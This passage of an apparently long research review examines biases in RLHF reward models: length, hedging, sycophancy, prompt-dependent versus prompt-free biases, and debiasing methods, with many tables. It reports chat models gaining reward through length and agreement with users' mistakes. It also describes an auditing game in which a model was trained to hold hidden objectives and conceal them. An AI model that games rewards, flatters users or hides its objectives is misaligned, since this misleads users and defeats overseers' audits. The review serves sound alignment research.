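The sensitivity rate also counts some noise as bias. For a Qwen version of Skywork V2, the edits made 270 correct judgments wrong and 200 wrong judgments correct. The edits were all meant to favor the rejected response, so the 200 corrections probably come from unintended changes in the rewriting. Accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. For the AllenAI model, 588 judgments became wrong and 161 became correct. Its accuracy fell by 14.2 points, which is much harder to attribute to noise.

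The tests of identity bias add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the chosen response and leave the rejected one unchanged. Across the seven reward models, sensitivity was 15% to 35% for gender and 18% to 55% for race. Some of this sensitivity could be a penalty for an odd opening. Repeating the test with some other irrelevant sentence would show whether it is.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models on human choices from the Arena platform, using only pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. The models agreed with people on 20% to 51% of these pairs, so most did worse than chance. Because the test excludes pairs in which style favors the response people preferred, it shows that the models rely on style but not how often this misleads them overall.

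### Length bias in both directions

A newer reward model can also penalize length too heavily. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* with school math problems, which have a clear quality standard. They paired an incorrect solution (about 184 words on average) with a correct one (about 171 words), then with a verbose version of the correct one (about 477 words). The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct solution higher.

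| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 8 billion parameters) | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI (Llama Instruct) | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but strongly favored the verbose ones. The newer models lost 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. The drop could also come from new mistakes in the verbose versions, since a relatively small language model wrote those versions.

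The AllenAI model penalized verbosity the most here, yet in JudgeBiasBench it scored the longer, worse response higher 38.2% of the time. Its length bias seems to run in opposite directions on math problems and general requests, so a single figure for length bias would be misleading.

### Hedging and expressed confidence

In the preference datasets, people often rejected responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Fein and colleagues studied hedges that keep the answer, comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", each followed by the same answer. This edit needs no rewriter, so it avoids unintended changes.

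By their standard, a reward model should rank the four possible responses in this order:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong.

All five reward models often violated it. On average, they ranked the correct answer above an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The table gives the results for the Llama version of Skywork V2, which led a major reward model leaderboard at the time.

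| Preference | School math | Academic subjects | Factual questions | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct over plain wrong | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| Hedged wrong over plain wrong | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Plain correct over hedged correct, on questions the model gets wrong | 100.0% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 91.4% |

On math problems, the reward model scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one almost three times out of four. The last row covers questions on which it ranks a wrong answer first even when no answer is hedged. It penalized hedging there too, so the penalty doesn't show that the model can identify the correct answer. The one clear exception among the other models was the AllenAI model, which scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one 62.6% of the time on factual questions.

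These results use only the quality standard, because Fein and colleagues did not ask people to make the same comparisons. They also depend on a single phrase, which makes up much of a one-line answer. JudgeBiasBench instead rewrites whole responses to sound more or less confident, and this changed only 6.3% of the same Skywork model's correct judgments.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on questions it gets wrong. The rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from 0.001 for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for the Llama version of Skywork V2.

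### Sycophancy under each standard

The reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues favored sycophancy slightly less often than people did, so they show no excess sycophancy when judged by skew alone. The quality standard gives a worse result. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five reward models they tested favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork V2 did best, while the AllenAI model, at 58%, was nearly as bad as the old DeBERTa model.

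Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, provide a test of the instruction standard, although with labels from language models instead of people. They started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy, and turned it into 329 scoring items, of which they used 89. Three language models each ranked candidate responses with the constitution as a guide, and also scored the responses on every item. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores,

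r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + … + w₈₉s₈₉(x, y),

with weights that best predicted the rankings.

A single response is not enough to identify sycophancy, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. To score this item, the grader removed that opinion from the prompt, obtained new responses and checked whether the substance had changed.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. With Gemma's labels, a more sycophantic response earned a higher reward when its other scores stayed the same. This doesn't prove that sycophancy itself influenced Gemma's labels, since sycophantic responses may have had some other appealing quality that the 89 items didn't measure. But all three models used the same constitution, so the written principles alone did not determine the sign of the weight.

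## Are most exploitable biases independent of the prompt?

Audits have found that reward models give too much reward for features that can be identified without the prompt, such as jargon, and for features that depend on what the user said, such as agreement with a mistake. Whether most exploitable biases are independent of the prompt depends on what one counts.

### Three meanings of "most"

"Most" can mean most of the biases by count, most of the unwanted variation they cause in reward, or most of the reward a chat model gains in training without giving better answers.

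Suppose a reward model has three biases, each of which gives a fixed bonus to responses with a certain feature. A bias applies to a share p of prompts and pays b points, and before training a share q of the responses to those prompts already have the feature. After training, all of them do. If the features occur independently and add no quality, each bias contributes

variation = p · b² · q(1 − q) and gain = p · b · (1 − q).

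Variation here is the variance among responses to the same prompt before training, averaged over prompts. The numbers below are invented.

| Bias | p | b | q | Variation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 20% | 4 | 5% | 0.152 | 0.76 |
| Complying with a harmful request | 2% | 2 | 10% | 0.007 | 0.04 |

Length is the only bias in the table that doesn't depend on the prompt. It makes up 33% of the biases by count, 61% of the unwanted variation and 39% of the unearned gain. Agreement causes less variation because the untrained chat model rarely agrees with mistakes, which also leaves more room for training to increase agreement.

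*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) offers a general way to measure variation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues approximate the reward by a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence, and call the best-fitting weights the reward's linear reliance on those features. The weights depend on which responses are used in the fit. Since training changes the responses a chat model writes, weights estimated before training may not describe the reward the model later exploits.

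Unearned gain most closely matches the definition of an exploitable bias, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a training run and an independent judgment of whether the answers improved.

### Sorting the known biases

The table sorts biases by what an auditor has to see in order to detect the feature. The examples in the last row come from an experiment with invented biases.

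| Kind | Examples | What the auditor has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the response | Length, lists, jargon, confident tone, praise, the style of a particular language model | The response |
| Relation between prompt and response | Agreeing with a user's mistake, complying with a harmful request, favoring an option for its place in the user's list | Both |
| Tied to a topic or language | Chocolate in recipes, English loanwords in Hindi | The response, and the topic or language if the response doesn't reveal it |

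Fein and colleagues tested two of these examples. To study style, they measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but every reward model they tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. They also found that moving the correct answer within a list of options shifted the reward models' preferences by 2% to 28%. An auditor may be unable to detect this bias without seeing the user's list, even though the bias has nothing to do with flattery or values.

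Some biases don't fit into one row. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt. The values expressed by the highest- and lowest-scoring words differed systematically with the reward model's base language model. These differences also appeared in reward models the researchers trained themselves, with the source and amount of preference data held constant. A reader can identify the values a word expresses without seeing the prompt, but needs the prompt to judge whether those values are relevant.

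### Praise and agreement

Sycophancy includes behaviors from two rows of the table. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A chat model might call the user brilliant and then repeat the wrong answer. The paper labels the compliment sycophantic praise whether or not the user is right, and a classifier can detect it from the output text alone.

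To label agreement, they need the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the true answer y*:

- genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*
- sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*.

An auditor who sees only "18 − 12 = 5" can tell that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model copied the user's mistake or made its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore also check that the model gives the right answer when the user expresses no opinion.

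Chat models represent genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise differently. In Qwen3-30B, the internal directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly unrelated by layer 25, at about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Adding one of these directions to the model's activations changed the matching behavior and left the other two almost unchanged. A reward model might not separate the behaviors so cleanly, but these results suggest that reducing praise would not necessarily reduce agreement with mistakes.

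A test based on praise can therefore miss the part of sycophancy that depends on what the user said. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* creates its sycophancy data by adding a flattering phrase to some responses, then tests whether reward models favor flattering wrong answers. A reward model could pass by learning to ignore the phrase and still favor responses that agree with users who are wrong.

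Even with praise, you need the prompt to tell whether the user deserves it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has contributed. Without the essay, you can recognize "this is a superb essay" as praise but can't tell whether it is an exaggeration.

A bias toward agreeing with the user can show up in the prompt-free component if many users make the same mistake. Suppose a reward model scores whichever of two answers the user suggests two points higher. Under the half rule of Mao and colleagues, the prompt-free gap is zero if half the users suggest each answer. If 80% suggest the wrong one, the gap is about 1.5 in favor of the wrong answer, although the reward model rewards only agreement.

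### Length in the reward models of 2023

The best evidence for the concentration claim is about length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and used each reward model to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD consists of dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

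Answers became longer in all three cases, and reward rose. To estimate how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The gain at equal length is

Σ (share of answers in bin) × (average reward after training − average reward before),

where the sum runs over all bins. The rest of the total gain comes from the shift towards longer answers.

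| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

By this measure, length accounts for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the length limit, so added length could contribute less.

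Singhal and colleagues then dropped the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

r(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|.

The reward is highest at a target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It doesn't use the prompt. The table shows how often a simulated judge, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
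|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Choosing the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length did about as well as training on the learned reward. The model trained on length also beat the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD, even though its answers were shorter on average, so extra length can't fully explain its wins. The penalty for drift may have kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, making it easier to reach the target length by adding description. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

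These results come close to measuring how much of the gain was unearned, but they don't establish it, because longer answers may have been more informative and the simulated judge may itself favor length.

The reward models' scores depended on length far more than the training labels did. The longer response had won in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs, depending on the dataset. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

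To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap between the chosen and rejected response in each training pair and averaged it over every pass through the data except the first. Most averages were near zero, so the reward models had learned little from most pairs. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs with strongly positive averages, while the models were confidently wrong on pairs with strongly negative averages, usually because the chosen response was shorter. A small set of easy pairs in which the chosen response is longer may therefore have had an outsized influence. Because the gaps are averaged over training, they show which pairs were easy for the models but not whether the models learned those pairs first.

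### What has changed since

Length affects newer reward models' scores much less. The correlations from 2023 imply that length alone could account for 30% to 52% of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt. In a similar measurement with 64 answers per prompt, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 across their five reward models, or about 1% of the variance. The two studies used different prompts and chat models, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Some of the newer reward models also penalize verbosity, as the audits showed.

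Training can still make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The average answer length on the Arena-Hard benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that takes length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average length.

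Longer output is not always a sign of length bias either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew quickly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so the paper does not count this growth as reward hacking.

The concentration claim could still be true despite the decline of length bias, because other surface features could replace length. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, found that a length penalty led a chat model to express more confidence, which is also visible in the response. But length bias is no longer enough to support the claim, and agreement with users' mistakes has been more persistent. Every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested still favored the user's wrong answer in at least 24% of cases.

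The same reward models also favored the user's answer when it was right, as they should, at rates from 60% for the oldest model to 99.6% for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues found no simple correction that reduced agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Relational biases probably account for a larger share of the exploitable reward in newer reward models than they did in 2023. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the reward gained from length and from agreement on a common scale.

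### Why sycophancy needs contrasting prompts

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the reward for agreement by collecting 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a misconception. For a significant share of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. However, each comparison used a single prompt, so those responses might have scored higher for another reason, such as their confident wording. Isolating the effect of agreement would require scoring the same responses while changing the user's stated belief.

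A method for training chat models uses this kind of contrast. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish social pressure from evidence. A user who explains how a drug moves through the body is giving evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. Let Q be a question, C and C′ two contexts with opposing evidence, and P a statement that applies pressure. With π as the distribution of the chat model's answers, they require

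π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q) and π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q).

Pressure shouldn't change the answer, but evidence should. A model that always gives the same answer meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose two prompts ask whether a new bus lane shortened journeys. The first includes a report of faster trips, and the second includes a report of slower ones. In both, the user claims to be a transport expert and insists that the lane worked. The answer "Yes, it worked" follows the evidence in the first case but gives in to pressure in the second. A score based on the response alone can't reward it in one case and penalize it in the other.

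The researchers built 800 groups of this kind from questions in mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has the two contexts, an answer without pressure for each, and six answers under three levels of pressure. The training reward combines five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** rewards answers that don't contradict the answer given without pressure.
- **Context fidelity** rewards answers that follow from the pressure-free answer for the same evidence.
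- **Position consistency** rewards a clear change of position when the evidence opposes the user.
- **The agreement penalty** covers hedging and support for the user's asserted opinion.
- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics.

Only the hedging check, which is half of the agreement penalty, can work from the response alone. The other checks compare the response with the user's opinion or with an answer to the same evidence.

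Training with this reward reduced sycophancy in all five models that Mohsin and colleagues report. For Mistral-7B on opinion questions, the measured shift between low and high pressure fell from 0.081 to 0.049, and the difference between answers to opposing evidence rose from 0.187 to 0.274. Sycophancy also fell by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from training.

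The sycophancy score of Gaebler and colleagues also relies on a contrast between prompts with and without the user's opinion. When they penalized high scores, chat models became less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even for kinds of text excluded from training.

Both results are strong evidence that an important bias can lie outside the prompt-free component. They don't show how much ordinary reward models reward sycophancy, so they can't establish whether most exploitable biases lie outside that component.

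### When a bias changes kind

A reward model can learn to apply a preference regardless of the prompt, even if people's preference depends on the prompt. For example, Community Alignment annotators seem to dislike irrelevant remarks about sustainability, and a reward model could learn to penalize remarks about sustainability even when they are relevant.

Suppose annotators take one point off for sustainability when it is irrelevant and add one point when it is relevant, and it is irrelevant in 95% of the pairs. A reward model that can only learn a single score for the topic will learn a penalty of about 0.89. That is nearly right for most prompts, but it scores a useful answer about household emissions almost two points too low. An auditor would correctly classify this as a prompt-free bias, even though it comes from annotators' judgments about relevance. Movva and colleagues recommend sampling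 responses that guard against such associations. Here, that could mean adding prompts where sustainability is useful.

Rewarding a chat model for a behavior on some prompts can also make that behavior more common on others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. One cause was a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI applied only to prompts that called for it. In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, this reward favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

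During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Mentions were still far more common with the prompt. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as they did without it. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and mentions rose again in that model, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The reward depended on the prompt, but some of the resulting behavior did not, so someone who looks only at when a chat model shows a habit can draw the wrong conclusion about the reward behind it.

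### Narrow biases in an auditing game

Biases may also be so narrow that few audits would encounter them. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objectives. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe how the researchers trained that model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it further to conceal them. Among the beliefs were that reward models

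- favor chocolate in recipes, even when it is completely inappropriate
- penalize nullable types in code written in Kotlin, a programming language
- penalize English loanwords in Hindi responses
- favor Spanish responses that contain a color word.

The researchers invented these biases, so the list isn't evidence of how common such biases are in real reward models. It shows what an auditor might have to look for. Some teams failed to find the hidden objectives even after tens of hours.

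Kocher and colleagues looked for traces of the biases in an open copy of the model. They fed ordinary web text to the model and to the version before the extra training, then listed the words whose scores had risen most. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" were near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The color bias appeared only with multilingual text, and a bias about writing probabilities as odds appeared with math problems. The biases an auditor finds therefore depend on the text used for the search.

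A narrow bias can still be independent of the prompt. Chocolate cake recipes and Kotlin code are both recognizable without the request. A reward model could therefore hold most of the biases listed above in u(y), for example by scoring recipes with chocolate higher than other recipes. If real reward models have many biases like these, counting biases could favor the concentration claim even though each one matters for only a few prompts.

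### Where auditors look

Any count of known biases also depends on how researchers search for them. Length takes one line of code to measure, and a language model can add lists or jargon to a response without access to the prompt. To test for a bias toward agreeing with the user, researchers need a prompt that contains the user's claim, the correct answer, and ideally a second prompt with a different claim. Biases that can be detected from the response alone are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the known ones.

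Movva and colleagues' method doesn't start from a list of features, but it uses only the responses, so it can detect how a response relates to the prompt only if the response's text shows it. In Community Alignment, it found "emphasizes sustainability" rather than "brings up something the user didn't ask about". It did find the refusals that LMArena voters disliked, probably because refusals have distinctive wording.

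Automated searches can also miss biases that affect few prompts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, filtered them using edited responses and grouped the results into six mechanisms. These include redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty, all of which are visible in the response. A bias that affects every prompt could appear in any of the 50 pairs, but one that affects 1% of prompts has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of them, and one that affects 0.1% has a 95% chance.

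Changing the prompt instead of the response can expose other biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generates hypotheses about what might influence a language model's decision, then edits the input to see whether the decision changes. It contrasts this approach with work on language models as judges that starts from a few known biases, such as length and position, and inserts them into responses.

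Unearned gain is less vulnerable to search bias because measuring it doesn't require a list of biases. A developer could compare a chat model's answers before and after training and keep the pairs in which independent judges see no improvement. The developer could then calculate how much of the reward gap remains when both answers are scored under other prompts they could plausibly address. Singhal and colleagues came closest to this, but they separated only length from the rest of the gain and used a simulated judge.

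## What happens when the prompt-free component is suppressed?

Suppressing the prompt-free component can show what it contains. If it is mostly bias, a reward model without it should rank answers better on independent tests, and a chat model trained on that reward model's scores should write better answers. If it also includes qualities that people reasonably want in any answer, such as clear writing, some of those results should get worse. No existing method removes exactly u(y), so interpreting a result requires knowing what the method changed.

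### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one response meets the request. The two responses alone determine an artifact A, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The preference label depends on S and possibly on A. *RRM* aims for a reward model that behaves as if A had no effect on the label.

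Ordinary preference data is provably not always enough to determine whether A has an effect. Suppose the probability of choosing the first response is σ(b·S + a·A), where S is how much better it answers the request and A is how much longer it is. Suppose also that A equals 2S in every pair, so better answers are always proportionally longer. The probability is then σ(S) whether the weights are b = 1 and a = 0, meaning people care only about the request, or b = 0 and a = 0.5, meaning they care only about length. The labels therefore can't distinguish the two. The proof uses this extreme case, and a weaker correlation would leave some evidence in the data, though possibly not much.

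The proposed remedy is to add response pairs. For each prompt, the method borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other random examples. With the prompt's own two responses, that makes six responses and 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new. The method treats a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied.

Suppose a user asks for a full guide to boiling eggs, and the annotator prefers the long guide to "About ten minutes". The borrowed responses come from a question about tax returns and one about repotting a fern, where the annotators also chose a long answer over a short one. In all three original pairs, the longer response wins. The method then produces these pairs for the egg request:

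| Pair | Number of pairs | Winner | Does the longer response win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg guide and short egg answer (original) | 1 | Egg guide | Yes |
| Egg guide and borrowed short answer | 2 | Egg guide | Yes |
| Short egg answer and borrowed long answer | 2 | Short egg answer | No |
| Borrowed long answer and borrowed short answer | 4 | Tie | Tie |
| Two answers of similar length | 6 | Egg answer, or a tie if both are borrowed | Does not apply |

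Nine of the pairs differ in length. The longer response wins three, loses two and ties four, so its win rate falls from 100% to 56%, counting each tie as half a win. The method does this without anyone specifying length as the problem. The same balancing applies to emojis, bold type or any other feature that is more common in chosen responses.

Training on the ties targets the prompt-free component most directly, because it pushes the reward gap between two responses to zero under an unrelated prompt. But these labels come from a rule rather than from people. The rule assumes that artifacts shouldn't matter, so the labels can't be used to test whether people care about artifacts. Liu and colleagues concede one exception, that a safe response is better than an unsafe one whatever the prompt, but their rule still labels the two a tie when both are taken from other prompts.

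### What the added pairs achieve

The researchers trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on about 700,000 preference pairs. The model reads both responses together and picks one, instead of scoring each separately. They checked half of the possible new pairs with the ordinary model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%.

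| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| Original and added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from hard chat, because the changes in the other three categories almost cancel out.

They then used each reward model to label answers from a Gemma chat model, and trained the chat model on those labels with direct preference optimization. For comparison, they included ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into a length part and a remainder, then discards the length part. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.

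| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| Added pairs without the ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| All added pairs | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

The chat model's length-adjusted win rate rose by 19 points and its raw win rate by only 2, with answers that were 29% shorter. This is a real improvement, and it means the extra length had raised the reward without making the answers much better. But most of the improvement may come from correcting for length alone. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 78% of the gain in the adjusted rate, although its raw win rate fell.

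The added pairs helped more when the reward model had more answers to choose from. When it picked the best of 64, they raised the raw win rate from 57.6% to 63.0% and cut the average length from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. When it picked the best of eight, the raw win rate rose by 3 percentage points. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that a biased reward model scores too highly.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on an artifact that certainly has no bearing on response quality. They inserted "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and at the start of some of the candidate answers. The reward model trained with the added pairs selected fewer answers with the phrase than the ordinary reward model did. The method can therefore weaken a prompt-free bias without anyone having to identify it first.

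### Finer judgment or only relevance?

Before filtering, only one in 15 pairs compares two answers to the same request. A reward model could satisfy all the others by learning to recognize relevance. Consider the invented rule

r(x, y) = R · (10 + L),

where R is 1 for a relevant response and 0 for an irrelevant one, and L is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Every borrowed response scores 0, so any two of them tie. Every relevant response scores at least 10 and beats them. Yet the long egg guide still gets an extra point when the user only wants the number of minutes. A test with unrelated prompts would find no prompt-free gap, and a chat model could exploit the bonus for length exactly as before.

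Real networks evidently don't learn this rule, since the chat model's answers became much shorter. The added pairs make length a poor predictor overall, and networks seem to rely on it less even for relevant answers. Still, relevance probably explains a large part of the gains. Removing the ties lowered the adjusted win rate by only 0.8 points and the raw rate by 0.1. On MT-Bench, another test of chat models, the version without ties scored slightly higher, 8.44 out of 10 against 8.31.

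Later studies that used this method as a baseline give further evidence. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on UltraFeedback, and Lu and colleagues did so on another dataset. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the pairs when training Gemma models with nine billion parameters.

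| Study | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, both responses read together | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, separate scores | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | +4.6 | −8.7 | +8.5 |

Only the gain in hard chat is consistent across studies. Much of that category comes from LLMBar, a test where many rejected responses are polished answers to a slightly different instruction. A reward model trained to detect responses taken from other prompts should do well there. In safety and reasoning, where both responses are usually relevant and the task is to pick the right one, the effect changes sign from study to study.

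### Adding judgments about quality

Srivastava and colleagues try to supply the finer judgments that borrowed responses lack. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify what makes an answer to a question good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects, and the better version becomes the preferred response in a new pair. Crome also places pairs of responses under unrelated questions and trains on them as ties, with the loss

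−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the reward gap. This loss has its minimum of 0.69 at a gap of 0 and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2.

An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Under the original question, the clearer and longer version is labeled better, but under an unrelated question the same two versions are labeled a tie. A fixed bonus for length would fit the first label but not the second, so training on both kinds of pairs discourages it. Every version of Crome trained with some form of tied pairs was more robust than one trained on the quality edits alone.

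The table compares three nine-billion-parameter Gemma models that read both responses together.

| Training | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Borrowed responses | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome's advantage over borrowed responses comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning, as we would expect if borrowed responses mainly teach relevance. With models that score each response separately, Crome was 3.3 points worse on hard chat but 10.9 points better on safety.

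Part of this advantage may come from knowledge that the reward model absorbs from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that made the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced it with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Crome's average lead over the borrowed-response method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. If the gain depends this much on which model makes the edits, removing bias can't be the whole explanation. Still, Crome didn't need a list of biases. The researchers tested it on 23 changes that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code, and it beat the borrowed-response method on 21 of them.

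### Naming the bias in advance

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, takes the opposite approach and starts from a named bias. Its method, DIR, aims to maximize

MI(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · MI(prediction; b),

where MI is mutual information, b is the bias label for a pair and λ sets the strength of the correction. For length, b records which response is longer. During training, a small classifier tries to predict b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model learns to predict people's choices while making the classifier's job harder. This can remove more complicated relationships than a penalty on linear correlation can, and Zhao and colleagues likewise object to length corrections that assume a linear relation.

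DIR nearly removed a planted bias toward bold text and lists. The researchers added pairs of identical text in which the bold or list version always won. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and list pairs 1.4%. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With DIR, the rates fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

The correlation between reward and length in real data was much harder to remove. Across responses in the RM-Bench test set, it fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, so length could account for 22% of the variance in reward instead of 28%. Unlike the planted bias, the length of real answers is often related to quality, so a method that preserves accuracy should preserve some of this correlation. These figures don't measure how much of the remaining correlation is bias.

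The researchers also used the reward model to train a Llama chat model. It averaged 66.2% on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, versus 63.3% for a Llama model trained with an existing Skywork reward model, and did better on eight of the nine. Its answers on Arena-Hard averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

Each additional bias requires its own labels and classifier. In a test with a planted flattering phrase, the ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time when the phrase appeared in the worse response. DIR raised this to 88.6% when it targeted the phrase alone, but only to 84.4% when it also targeted length. Untargeted biases remain, and Lamparth and colleagues found that training can shift towards them.

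### Editing a finished reward model

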